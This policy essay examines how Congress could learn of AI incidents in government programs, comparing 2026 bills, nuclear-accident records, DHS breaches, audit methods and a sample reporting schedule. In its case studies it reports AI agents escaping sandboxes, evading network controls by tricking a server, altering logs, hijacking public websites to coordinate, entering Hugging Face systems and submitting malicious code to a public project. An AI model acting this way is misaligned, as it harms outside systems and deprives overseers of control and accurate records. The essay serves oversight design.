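The duty would have fallen on the SEC, the Census Bureau and the Education Department because the agents reached their systems. The agents belonged to a private company, so these were not incidents in a government AI program. If the Education Department had been running the agents and they had attacked a company's website, the cyber law would apply less clearly. The department could say that its own systems were safe. It would find it harder to deny that its agents had broken the law or its security rules, but even then it would have to notify Congress only if the incident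 was major.

Members learned about these events mostly from public sources. On September 9, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a letter about new evidence that its agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate with each other. A week later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a voluntary process for disclosing such behavior, along with six reports covering the previous six months. Bloomberg News was among the first to report the SEC and Census activity. In Reuters' *OpenAI’s models accessed public US Census, SEC data, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), OpenAI said it was notifying organizations whose systems might be affected and expected to notify more. An agency that receives one of these notices has no general duty to pass it on to Congress.

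### The AI bills of 2026

Several bills would create duties to report AI incidents, but most either regulate companies or do not require reports to Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, covers the government's own systems. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported the bill on May 20, two months before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Section 703 would give the intelligence agencies 180 days to set up a process to "systematically track and evaluate incidents" in their AI systems, but it would not require them to tell Congress about those incidents.

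The section also defines incidents narrowly, as events that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, such as a foreign hacker stealing or corrupting a model. If an intelligence agency's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the compromised systems would have been Hugging Face's. The agency could have decided that its own AI system was working normally, so there was nothing to track.

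Another part of section 703 would direct the Director of National Intelligence to consider policies for logging what AI agents do and for detecting "unexpected behavior" that might threaten intelligence information. The definition of an agent excludes systems that only advise a person, so these policies would not cover an AI tool that wrongly identified a school as a military target for an analyst to review. Section 702 would partly address such errors by ordering a review of AI in lethal targeting and a report to the intelligence committees within 180 days.

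Section 705 would require the Director to send the intelligence committees a classified report every 180 days on novel uses of AI that any agency was considering for the coming year. The report would include planned uses that contravene a restriction in the agency's own inventory of AI uses. But section 705 would not require a report if an AI agent contravened the same restriction without permission. Congress could close much of this gap by adding a sentence to section 703 requiring that the most serious tracked incidents be reported to the committees.

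The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act are broader proposals that would regulate advanced AI through a new office in the Commerce Department. None was law in early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each bill would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add AI containment language to Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Containment rules would set a limit that the regulator could use to define a breach, but Congress would learn of a breach only if the bill also required someone to report it.

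Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval tied to that planned milestone could come too late, because an unreleased research model caused most of the trouble at OpenAI in July, before any application for release would have been due.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators could learn of an incident without waiting for the company to report it, so the draft is the most promising of the three for detecting incidents. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

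| Proposal | Does it cover the government's own systems? | Who would hear of an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4615 | Yes, in intelligence agencies | The agencies; no incident notice to Congress |
| Gillibrand bill | Yes, in the Pentagon | The Pentagon, then Congress within 7 days |
| H.R. 8800 | Yes, in the Pentagon | A Pentagon official; Congress would get annual totals |
| Moran bill | No, it covers companies | The Commerce Department, then Congress within 48 hours in the most serious cases |
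| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Mainly companies' models | Probably the Commerce Department; any duty to tell Congress is uncertain |

The three regulatory bills would cover a model that the Pentagon buys from a company, because the company developed it. They would be poorly suited to supervising how the Pentagon then uses it, since a Commerce official usually has no authority over a military operation. The new regulator would also be in the same department as the government's AI testing center. If the center had an incident like the British institute's, the regulator might have to report on its own colleagues. A direct duty to notify a committee would avoid that conflict.

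### A channel to China

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The public announcement does not specify which incidents either side would report, or whether these include incidents in its own military or intelligence programs. Such a channel connects two executive branches, so unless Congress adds its own reporting requirement, China's government could learn of an American AI incident before any American legislator does.

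Washington and Moscow made a similar arrangement in 1971, agreeing to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. They were right to put speed first, because either side might otherwise have mistaken the other's accident for an attack. An AI agent that escaped from an American military network into a Chinese one could cause the same kind of misunderstanding.

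Existing law may give Congress the text of the arrangement with China, but not the messages sent under it. The State Department must send Congress the texts of international agreements and of some important nonbinding arrangements, generally every month. A warning about an incident would not normally count as a new agreement.

Congress could require the executive to notify the responsible committee on the same day it sends an incident message to a foreign government. Few secrets could justify telling a rival power about an incident but not a cleared committee. The committee should also receive incoming messages, at least when China reports an incident that affects an American system. An exception might be necessary if China would share a fact only if very few people learned it.

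### A full committee or a few leaders

The executive usually prefers to tell as few legislators as possible. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. For some of the Pentagon's most secret programs, the Secretary of Defense may give certain information only to the senior members of the defense committees. Both arrangements reduce the risk of a leak and let an official telephone everyone within an hour.

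But if only a few leaders are briefed, they may not be able to do much with what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members briefed on a secret surveillance program, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney." He felt unable to evaluate the program, and secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff. An AI incident would present the same difficulty, because the person who can tell whether a model's access to a server was trivial or alarming will often be a committee aide with technical training.

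A full committee can hold a hearing, question officials and vote to issue a subpoena, but it is larger. When the House Armed Services Committee approved H.R. 8800, 56 members voted. The intelligence committees are much smaller, but their members don't supervise every program that uses AI. If every notice goes to every interested committee, each may assume that another is following up. The cyber law's list can include nine or more committees for a single agency.

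The best default is probably for agencies to notify one lead committee in each chamber, with all its members and at least two cleared technical staff entitled to see every notice. For a Pentagon program this would be the Armed Services Committee, and for an intelligence program the Intelligence Committee. Other committees would receive a copy if the incident affected programs they supervise. An agency should not be able to choose the committee after an incident, since it would have a reason to pick the one that asks the fewest questions.

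Agencies could still be allowed to notify only leaders for a short time. The covert action law requires the President to justify continued limits on who is notified after 180 days, but that would be far too long for AI. A rule could let an agency tell four senior members immediately and wait up to a week to tell the full committee, or longer if the agency head gave the four members a written reason.

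A reporting rule should also apply inside the government's most secret programs. In December 2024, Congress changed the law on controlled access programs, which protect especially sensitive intelligence, and applied the new provision to new compartments and subcompartments inside them, according to the U.S. Code. If a rule on reporting AI incidents lacked similar wording, an agency could move an AI test into a new compartment and tell the usual committee nothing about it.

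### What the committees receive, and when

If an agency sends the usual unclassified letter with a classified annex, the annex could name the target of an intelligence operation or describe an unpatched software flaw. The letter would give the dates of the event and its discovery, the kind of system, the severity and whether the behavior has stopped. Members without access to the annex could still learn that something had happened and ask the right committee about it.

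A public summary lets outside experts, companies and other governments check the official account and repair the same weakness. It also makes it harder for a committee to ignore an incident. The main objection is that a summary may help an attacker, so the agency should be able to delay the technical details until it has fixed the problem. For classified programs, the public might receive only a count of incidents by severity, which is less useful but better than nothing.

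A legislature can combine immediate notices of High events, each reported separately as Hanford's releases are, with a quarterly digest of lesser incidents, near misses and unexplained anomalies. Sending an immediate notice for every event would make the serious ones easy to miss, and an annual digest would often arrive after the agency had replaced the model.

The agency should also note in the digest which events look connected. In the government websites case, a committee would have learned more from one page on agents probing many agencies than from a separate letter about each agency. If a later event changes the severity of an earlier one, the agency should send an individual notice at once rather than wait for the end of the quarter.

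### How much to leave to the executive

The executive has serious reasons for wanting discretion over what it tells Congress and when. Members or their staff might leak. An early report might be wrong and cause a panic. Executive staff who are trying to contain an AI agent should not have to stop to prepare a briefing. The U.S. Code reflects part of this argument by requiring intelligence reports only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods.

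Presidents have also long claimed constitutional authority, as commander in chief, to control national security secrets, and the Supreme Court gave the claim some support in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). But that case was about a worker's security clearance, not Congress, so it does not settle how far a statute can require the President to share secrets with a committee.

Delaying notice to Congress has sometimes protected lives. President Jimmy Carter withheld notice of secret operations during the Iran hostage crisis, including the one that got six American diplomats out of Tehran in January 1980 with Canada's help. A leak could have killed the diplomats. President Ronald Reagan later used the same kind of discretion to hide a policy. In January 1986 he approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. The law required notice "in a timely fashion",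 but members learned of the sales about ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine had exposed them. The Justice Department then argued that the President had almost unlimited discretion over when to notify Congress.

Both presidents were protecting operations that had not finished. An incident notice describes something that has already gone wrong, so a leak is less likely to ruin a plan. The main exceptions are ongoing incidents and those that reveal a flaw an enemy could use.

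The other objections are reasons to improve the notice, and most of them do not justify withholding it. A first notice can leave out the cause and the secret source. A liaison officer can send it while the technical staff keep working. The committee cannot use it to stop the response, because notice is not a request for permission. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, for example, the President must report intelligence activities to the committees but does not need their approval for them.

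A workable law could therefore require notification but leave the executive some control over the details. The agency head could delay a notice to the full committee to protect a life or a response in progress. He or she would have to put the reason in writing, tell the senior members and renew the delay every few days.

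## Checking whether silence means that nothing happened

If an oversight committee receives no incident notices for a year, it needs evidence from outside the program's reports to tell whether the program was safe or whether its staff missed incidents, rated them too low or hid them. The records of American nuclear weapon accidents show how much an official count can differ from the files.

### Thirty-two accidents or a thousand

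The Pentagon's official list has 32 nuclear weapon accidents, all between 1950 and 1980. Eric Schlosser, who wrote *Command and Control*, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a 225-page record of about 1,000 "accidents and incidents" from July 1957 to March 1967 alone, and he compares the two in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023). Only 21 of the official accidents fall in that period, so the longer record has nearly 50 times as many events for the same years.

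Most of the gap comes from different definitions. The official list counts an event only if it involved a launch that could start a war, a detonation or fire, contamination, the loss of a weapon, or a danger to the public. The longer record, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, dates from October 1967 and covers anything likely to interest people responsible for the weapons. Schlosser concedes that some of its entries are trivial.

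Other counts differ for similar reasons. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) counts about 66 American accidents by using the Pentagon's 1957 definition, under which major mechanical damage to a weapon qualified as an accident. According to Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013), a 1970 report for Sandia, the weapons laboratory, counted weapons instead of events.

| Count | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
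| Official list | 1950–1980 | 32 accidents |
| Official list, in the years of Schlosser's record | July 1957–March 1967 | 21 accidents |
| Maggelet and Oskins | 1945–2008 | About 66 accidents |
| Schlosser's record | July 1957–March 1967 | About 1,000 accidents and incidents |
| Sandia's 1970 report | 1950–March 1968 | At least 1,200 weapons in "significant" accidents and incidents |

The Pentagon defended its list of accidents in *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*. Its researchers had reviewed all the available records and believed the list was complete, though they allowed that an early accident might have gone unreported. They also explained why they had dropped two events from an older list. In one, a small rocket on a missile had fired without damaging the missile or its warhead. In the other, a warhead had fallen about eight feet and was only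 dented. Schlosser gives the Pentagon some credit for including 16 accidents that could not have caused a nuclear explosion.

Definitions do not explain every omission from the official list of accidents. In January 1961, a fighter plane at Lakenheath, an air base in England, accidentally dropped its fuel tanks when the pilot started the engines. The fuel ignited, and flames engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the plane before firefighters put them out. This accident is not on the list, although a very similar one at a Pacific base in January 1959 is. Schlosser suggests that accidents abroad are easier to hide, and says that both governments denied the Lakenheath fire. Location can't be the whole explanation, because the list includes several other accidents at overseas bases.

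The reports also did not reach people who needed them. Robert Peurifoy and William Stevens, Sandia's leading safety engineers during the Cold War, had never seen the longer record until Schlosser showed it to them. The Pentagon had considered hundreds of the incidents too minor to report to Sandia's safety staff, including one in which smoke poured from a warhead after a short circuit. As early as 1959, a Sandia study had recommended a channel for reporting all accidents and incidents to the Atomic Energy Commission, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

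A committee overseeing AI should ask how a program defines an accident as well as how many it counted. It should also ask how many events the program considered and left out, since any accident missing from the count is most likely to be among them.

### Late word of break-ins at Homeland Security

In a more recent case, human hackers broke into a network that the Department of Homeland Security uses to share sensitive but unclassified information. Security systems flagged the intrusion as early as May 15, 2026. Analysts twice dismissed alerts that month as false positives, and the department did not declare a breach until June 4, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (2026).

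According to TechRepublic's *DHS Confirms Breach of Homeland Security Information Network*, the public learned of the breach after people familiar with it spoke to the news site Nextgov. By July 7 a House committee was asking for details (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House committee wants details on DHS network hack*). If the breach was a "major incident" and the department had a reasonable basis to conclude so on June 4, it had to notify Congress by June 11. It is unclear whether the department considered the breach major or when it first told a committee.

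The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, is reviewing this breach and others. One person familiar with the review expects GAO to fault the department for delays in notifying Congress, according to *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026). GAO does not appear to have published the review by early December 2026. The department has used the notice law before. A March 2025 letter from Senator Chuck Grassley cites a supplemental notice the department sent to Congress about an earlier hack (Grassley, 2025).

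Besides the weak reporting at Homeland Security, GAO has found significant deficiencies in how the Pentagon reports cyber incidents, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Signed statements that there is nothing to report

The simplest check is to require a signed statement for every quarter in which a program reports no incidents. Because each statement has a due date, a committee can see when one is missing. The requirement also makes concealment riskier, because knowingly lying in a document that the law requires an official to send to Congress can be a crime. The National Security Act already has a similar rule, under which the heads of intelligence agencies must certify each year that they have given the intelligence committees everything they are required to, or explain what is missing.

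But an official can honestly sign a statement that turns out to be wrong. On August 29, 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said of another breach that "no sensitive data was extracted from any DHS networks." On September 10, a department task force found that the hacker had stolen data from two DHS agencies, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Stole Sensitive Data From FEMA, Border Patrol* (2025). A spokesperson said there had been no evidence of the theft when Noem spoke, the news station KRDO reported.

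A formal certificate could fail in the same way as Noem's public assurance. It should therefore state which records staff searched, what share of those records they read and which alerts were still under investigation. "We found no incidents in the 60 percent of runs we reviewed" is more useful to a committee than "there were no incidents". The signer should also have to correct the statement within a few days of learning it was wrong.

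In a classified program, the statement takes little time, but the signer needs clearance for every test it covers. Otherwise, an official could honestly report no incidents because they didn't know about several in a secret compartment. The head of each compartment could instead sign a separate statement. The committee, or its few members with the necessary access, would need a list of the compartments. If the list had 14 compartments and only 13 statements arrived, they would know which compartment to ask about.

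### Comparing logs with reports

Auditors can also look for incidents in the system's logs and check whether the program reported them. A random sample gives a reasonable estimate of how often common problems occur. If auditors read 300 randomly chosen runs and find no unreported incidents, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all runs contain one.

That is weak reassurance for a large program, because 1 percent of the imaginary laboratory's 200,000 monthly runs would still be 2,000 runs. If only two runs a month involved a grave incident, a random sample of 300 would have about a 0.3 percent chance of including either one.

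Auditors should therefore also search the records that are likely to contain serious incidents. They could review every alert that staff closed without filing a report, every run that someone stopped early and every unexpected connection to an outside system. The first group would have included the dismissed alerts at Homeland Security and OpenAI's alert of June 27.

This check fails if the logs are incomplete. The Homeland Security intruders deleted logs, and OpenAI's agents tried to alter theirs. A program should copy each entry immediately to a separate system where the agents under test cannot change or delete it. Staff should have to explain any gap in the logs, even without other signs of an incident.

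Comparing logs is expensive and risky in a classified program. Full logs may contain secret prompts, intelligence sources or details of a planned military operation, so every auditor needs the right clearances. A central archive of logs from many programs would also be a valuable target for spies. It would be safer for auditors to work inside each facility and take out only the number of unreported events, with a short classified description of each. This would require more secure rooms and travel, and make it harder for auditors to spot the same problem at two sites.

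### Inspectors with their own access

An auditor who has to ask the agency for records may not get them. GAO spent 18 months examining how six agencies had protected their data from misuse by teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative. Four agencies gave GAO incomplete information and two did not respond, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026).

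One agency's general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member. Other agencies cited litigation or the nature of the information. GAO replied that these objections did not reduce its legal right to the records. It still could not determine how much access the DOGE teams had, and the full title of its report *DOGE* (2026) includes the words "Congress and the Public Lack Assurance". An agency could refuse to hand over the logs of an AI test for the same reasons, although this audit was not about AI incidents.

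Inspectors general are in a better position because they work inside the agencies they investigate. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's inspector general, for example, established how late the agency had been in telling Congress about its 2015 breach. A House committee also investigated, and its chairman, Lamar Smith, accused the agency of "intent to evade congressional oversight", according to Federal News Network. A late notice alone does not prove intent, but the delay itself would have been hard to prove without the inspector general's dates.

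An AI program could give inspectors a permanent account that lets them read its logs and incident records without asking. The account should be read-only, and the program should record what they open. Inspectors could then visit without warning and compare what they find with the latest notice to the committee.

The main difficulty is finding qualified inspectors. Few inspectors understand AI agents well enough to recognize a subtle escape, and fewer still have the clearances for a secret weapons or intelligence program. Each new inspector is also another person who could leak or lose secrets. Inspectors can also be denied access on national security grounds. The Secretary of Defense may stop an inspector general's investigation to protect certain secrets, but the inspector general must then tell congressional committees within 30 days. That notice would give a committee a strong reason to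 ask questions.

### Routes for staff to reach a committee

If managers suppress a report, a staff member may be the only person who can tell the committee. According to Schlosser, Peurifoy was able to raise the neglected safety problems in nuclear weapons with Senator John Glenn in 1989 only because Glenn happened to be visiting Sandia. Schlosser told Nextgov that the system should have had its own way to reveal such problems.

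Intelligence employees and contractors can now legally report "urgent concerns" to Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether a complaint seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. But an agency head can withhold a complaint. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld one about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, even though the inspector general had found it credible. The committees received it only after the inspector general told them it existed.

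An AI program could let staff report directly to a named committee aide and the inspector general at the same time. Staff should be able to report unexplained anomalies as well as broken rules, since an engineer may not know whether an agent's behavior was illegal or merely strange.

Staff will use such a route only if they trust the protection that comes with it. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection*, published in September 2026, examined 73 retaliation cases that Homeland Security's inspector general opened and closed in fiscal years 2018 to 2025. Thirty-nine of the investigations took more than three years. For each of the 11 complaints that the inspector general substantiated, the Secretary missed the 30-day legal deadline for deciding what to do. As of May 2026, six still had no decision. An engineer who knew these figures could reasonably decide not to report an incident.

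Congress could shorten the wait by letting employees keep their pay and clearance while an investigation continues, but an agency may have good reason to suspend someone's access to secrets. A secure route also requires cleared committee staff, a protected telephone line or meeting room, and time to deal with mistaken complaints.

### Comparing near misses with incidents

A committee can look for signs of underreporting by comparing the number of near misses a program reports with the number of incidents. Suppose two similar programs each report two serious incidents a year, but one also reports 90 near misses and the other reports three. The second program may have better barriers, but it is at least as likely that its staff don't notice or don't report near misses.

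Nobody knows the normal ratio of minor to serious incidents for AI. In 1931 the insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich estimated that workplaces had 300 accidents without injury for every one that caused a major injury. Later researchers questioned his figures, and ratios vary widely between hazards. Schlosser's record implies about 47 lesser events for each official nuclear accident, but that ratio depends on what the Pentagon counted as an accident. A committee should therefore compare a program with its own past and with similar programs, using the same definitions.

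A sudden change in the ratio is more informative than the ratio itself. If near-miss reports fell by half after a new manager arrived while the number of runs stayed the same, the committee would have a reason to send inspectors. A manager who knew about the comparison could file dozens of reports of trivial near misses to make the ratio look normal, so inspectors should read a sample of the reports.

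This check costs little because the program needs to send only totals. Even totals can reveal secrets, such as how heavily an intelligence agency is testing a new system, but the program can put them in a classified annex. The greater expense is training staff to classify events consistently, because the ratio means very little if they don't.

### Estimating how many events are missing

Comparing two lists of events can show roughly how many are missing from both. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

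Suppose a program reports 40 events in a year. An independent audit of the same period finds 30, of which 12 are also in the program's reports. These numbers are invented too. The program had reported 12 of the audit's 30 events, or 40 percent. If it reported 40 percent of all events, its 40 reports imply a total of 100:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

| | Found by the audit | Missed by the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
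| Reported by the program | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Not reported by the program | 18 | 42 (estimated) | 60 (estimated) |
| Total | 30 | 70 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The two lists together contain 58 different events, so the estimate implies that another 42 are on neither list. Only 12 events appear on both lists, so chance could change the estimated total considerably. A standard formula gives a range of roughly 65 to 130.

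The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that the audit is equally likely to find an event whether or not the program reported it. Both lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition. The auditors must recognize when two records describe the same event, which can be difficult if names and times have been removed under secrecy rules.

Independence often fails because some events are easier to find than others. An agent that crashes a server will probably appear on both lists, while one that quietly reads a forbidden file may appear on neither. Suppose there really are 100 events, half of them easy to find and half hard:

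| | Easy events | Hard events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Reported by the program | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Found by the audit | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| On both lists, on average | 17.5 | 0.5 | 18 |

The program still reports 40 events and the audit still finds 30, but they now have 18 in common. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 18, or about 67, when the true total is 100. Both sources are finding the same easy cases, which increases the overlap and makes the program's reporting look more complete than it is.

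The estimate can also be far too high. This happens if auditors look only at alerts that the program closed without a report, because they will find few events that it did report and the overlap will be small. Searching those alerts is a good way to catch hidden incidents, but for this estimate auditors should use a separate search, designed without looking at the program's reports.

Auditors can test the program's reporting by planting a known number of harmless events. If they plant 20 and the program reports 8, it caught 40 percent of that kind of event. They should plant subtle events as well as obvious ones and report the results separately. In a classified program, someone outside the test team would have to know about every planted event, so that nobody shuts down a real operation or warns a foreign government in response to one.

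## Three events taken through one reporting schedule

The illustrative schedule below combines methods from nuclear, military and cyber reporting. Nobody has tried it in an AI program. It is written for an imaginary secret US defense laboratory that answers to the two Armed Services Committees. Staff first make the system safe, then choose a level for the event within two hours of discovering it.

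| Level | Trigger | First notice to the agency's duty officer | Notice to the committees | Follow-up report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | An agent acts on outside people or systems without specific permission; an agent alters real logs; someone may have copied the model; staff confirm a doubt about a safety control in use, or cannot resolve it in 72 hours | 2 hours after categorization | 24 hours after discovery | 7 and 60 days after discovery, then every 30 days until the case closes |
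| Low | A breach of limits inside the program; a new doubt about a safety control in use | 2 hours after categorization | Quarterly digest | 10 business days after categorization |
| Informational | A serious attempt that a working barrier stopped; a doubt about any other safety assumption | Close of the next business day | Quarterly digest | 10 business days after categorization |
| Log only | Any other anomaly | None | A total in the quarterly digest | None |

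If only luck kept an event from causing harm, staff give it the level it would have had if the harm had occurred. If they later raise an event to High, the deadlines for the committee notice and the follow-up run from the time of that change, and the notice gives both dates. Staff also send a High notice to the model's developer within 24 hours, because other customers may be using the same model.

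Every first notice contains the six items listed in the Energy Department's occurrence order, as far as staff know them. A High notice adds when the behavior began and ended, how staff know it has stopped, a minimum count, the other programs that use the model, who else knows, and the date of the next report.

### Reasons for the numbers

- Both two-hour limits come from the Energy Department. Two hours is enough to compare an event with a short list, and the first notice can be a telephone call. The military's 15 minutes would be too short, because staff usually have to read a log before they know what an agent did.
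- The 24-hour limit leaves at least 20 hours after the duty officer hears to write a letter, prepare a classified annex and reach cleared committee staff. A three-day limit would have been about as long as the whole British incident of July 2026.
- In 72 hours, staff can repeat a test with new questions and check whether the answers had leaked into the training data. A longer wait would be risky if the model is still training.
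- The British institute published its count of actions seven days after discovery, having reviewed 122 runs. A larger test might produce only a partial count in that time.
- The 60-day limit is the Energy Department's. The 30-day updates allow for slower questions, such as whether an agent thought its targets were real, which the institute could not yet answer in its August account.
- Ten business days, also from the Energy Department, gives staff time to find out whether a strange result was a bug.
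- The digest is due 20 days after each quarter ends, so that staff can finish their reports on the last events and clear the text. A laboratory with the 198 Low and Informational events a month imagined earlier would have nearly 600 to cover, so it would have to group them by cause.

The seven-day count also depends on getting the records, so the laboratory needs a right to see any that a contractor holds. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would help because it calls for a mechanism for timely access to logs, system data and model information.

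### The British incident in a secret program

Suppose the laboratory had run the British institute's test in secret on the same dates. AISI reported that the alert came on the morning of July 28 but gave no hour, so these times assume it came at 9:00 a.m.

| Date and time (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| Saturday, July 25 | The test begins |
| Tuesday, July 28, 9:00 a.m. | Staff receive the alert (discovery) |
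| 10:00 a.m. | Staff have ended every run |
| By 11:00 a.m. | Staff categorize the event as High |
| By 1:00 p.m. | The duty officer hears |
| Wednesday, July 29, by 9:00 a.m. | The committees and the developer hear |
| August 4 | The first follow-up report gives the number of runs and actions |
| September 26 | The 60-day report gives causes and corrections |
| October 26 | The first 30-day update is due |

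This event should be quick to categorize because an agent submitted malicious code to a real project. A trigger based only on written limits could have led to a dispute, because the task prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify how they could use the internet (OpenAI, 2026).

Secrecy would make it harder to warn people outside the program. The institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. A secret program would need to do the same, perhaps through a government office that already sends cyber warnings and could do so without naming the program. Telling the developers would be easier if they have staff with security clearances. In the real case, the institute told OpenAI on August 3, six days after discovery.

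The notice should go to the committees in writing, because a meeting can take weeks to arrange. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute in July 2026. On September 7 its chair, Liam Byrne, complained that the institute had only just replied, and had offered a date during a recess (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The committee wanted to discuss AI and the workforce, but a briefing on an incident could be delayed in the same way.

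### The first notice

This notice contains only what staff could plausibly have known on the first afternoon. The times, the reference number and the details of other programs are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Notice | First notice, incident 2026-014. Sent July 28, 4:00 p.m. |
| Level and trigger | High. An agent acted on an outside system without specific permission. |
| Place and event | Cyber test network. An agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. Data also left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. |
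| Count so far | At least 1 of 122 runs. Staff are still reading the others. |
| Began and ended | The test began on July 25. Staff do not yet know when the agent first acted outside it. The latest known activity was on July 28. |
| Discovery | July 28, 9:00 a.m., from a security alert. |
| Has it stopped? | Staff ended all runs by 10:00 a.m. and isolated the machines. They have not yet checked whether the agent left accounts or files online that other agents could use. |
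| Known harm | None so far. Staff do not know whether anyone has run the code. |
| Effect on operations | All related tests are on hold. |
| Cause | Not yet known. |
| Other users of the model | Two other defense programs, named in the classified annex. |
| Who else knows | The duty officer, since 11:40 a.m., and the developer's cleared contact, since 3:00 p.m. The website that hosts the project does not know yet. |
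| Next report | August 4, or within 24 hours if staff find an error. |

The entry on whether the event has stopped would have mattered in the real case, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

By August 4, the count would have risen to 10 runs and 19 actions, and the list of recipients would have included a second developer. Because the contents of the reports would be fixed in advance, members would not have to negotiate for basic facts the way they did with OpenAI. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) found that Anthropic's answer to a request of the same date was also incomplete.

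### One day, one week or one year

The table compares when legislators would have heard. It assumes that officials knew on July 28 that the event was serious enough to report.

| Rule | Legislators hear by | Days after discovery | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative schedule | July 29, 2026 | 1 | A notice about this event |
| Seven-day rule | August 4, 2026 | 7 | A notice about this event |
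| Seven days for a contractor, then seven for the department | August 11, 2026 | 14 | A notice about this event |
| The ministerial statement in Britain | September 7, 2026 | 41 | A public statement without dates or counts |
| Yearly report | Between January 1 and December 31, 2027 | 157 to 521 | One more event in a total |

The yearly row uses the House Armed Services Committee's draft, which sets no date within the year.

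Notifying the committees after one day instead of seven would have given them six more days to ask the agency to preserve its logs and check the other programs using the same model. It would not have helped contain this incident, because staff had stopped every run within an hour. The extra days would matter much more if the agents were still running.

The yearly report works far less well for a secret program than for a public one. The British institute published its own account on August 4, but a secret laboratory would publish nothing, so most members might never see more than a number in a table.

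### A blocked attempt that harmed nobody

OpenAI's technical report describes an example from a training run on May 8, 2026. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to trick an internal server into fetching outside material for it. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the server.

If this had happened at the imaginary laboratory, and a monitor had alerted an engineer at 3:00 p.m., the schedule would have run as follows:

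1. By 5:00 p.m. on Friday, May 8, the engineer categorizes the attempt as Informational, because a working barrier stopped it.
2. By the close of business on Monday, May 11, the duty officer hears.
3. By Friday, May 22, the laboratory reports whether the barrier would stop a better attempt.
4. By July 20, the committees read about it in the digest for April to June.

Agents at OpenAI had successfully used the same kind of trick by May 26, four days after the report would have been due. A report that covered only the barrier's success would have been accurate but of little use. An engineer who tested the server for the same weakness might have found it in time, although the agents later found other ways out.

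The agents reached the internet without permission, which would have been a High event. An internal team at OpenAI noticed disallowed internet access in late May. Under this schedule, a committee would have heard about it within a day, more than five weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

Waiting until the next business day is safe only if staff stop the run. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that was trying to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. If the imaginary laboratory stopped the run after every serious blocked attempt, it would lose fewer than 0.1 percent of its 200,000 runs, even if all 180 of its monthly Informational events were of this kind.

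### A capability jump that nobody listed

The third event is invented. The laboratory is training a model and tests it every week on finding flaws in network software. It has predicted in writing that the model will score 10 to 25 percent in early October, and its milestone rule requires a notice at 80 percent. At 9:00 a.m. on Monday, October 5, an engineer sees a score of 58 percent.

The safety case for the training run depends on the model being unable to find a new flaw in the server that supplies its software. That server is a control in use, so staff categorize the event as Low by 11:00 a.m., even though the laboratory does not have to send a milestone notice and the model has broken no limit. They disconnect the training machines from the server, and the duty officer learns of the event by 1:00 p.m.

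Staff now have until 9:00 a.m. on Thursday to explain the score. On Wednesday at 2:00 p.m., a second test with new questions gives 55 percent. This makes a bug or leaked answers a much less likely explanation, so staff raise the event to High. The committees hear about it by 2:00 p.m. on Thursday, October 8, 77 hours after the engineer first saw the score. The follow-up reports are due on October 14 and December 6.

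Suppose instead that the second test gives 19 percent and staff find that the original answers had leaked into the training data. They can lower the event to Informational if an official outside the team agrees. The committees would read about it in the digest due on January 20, 2027.

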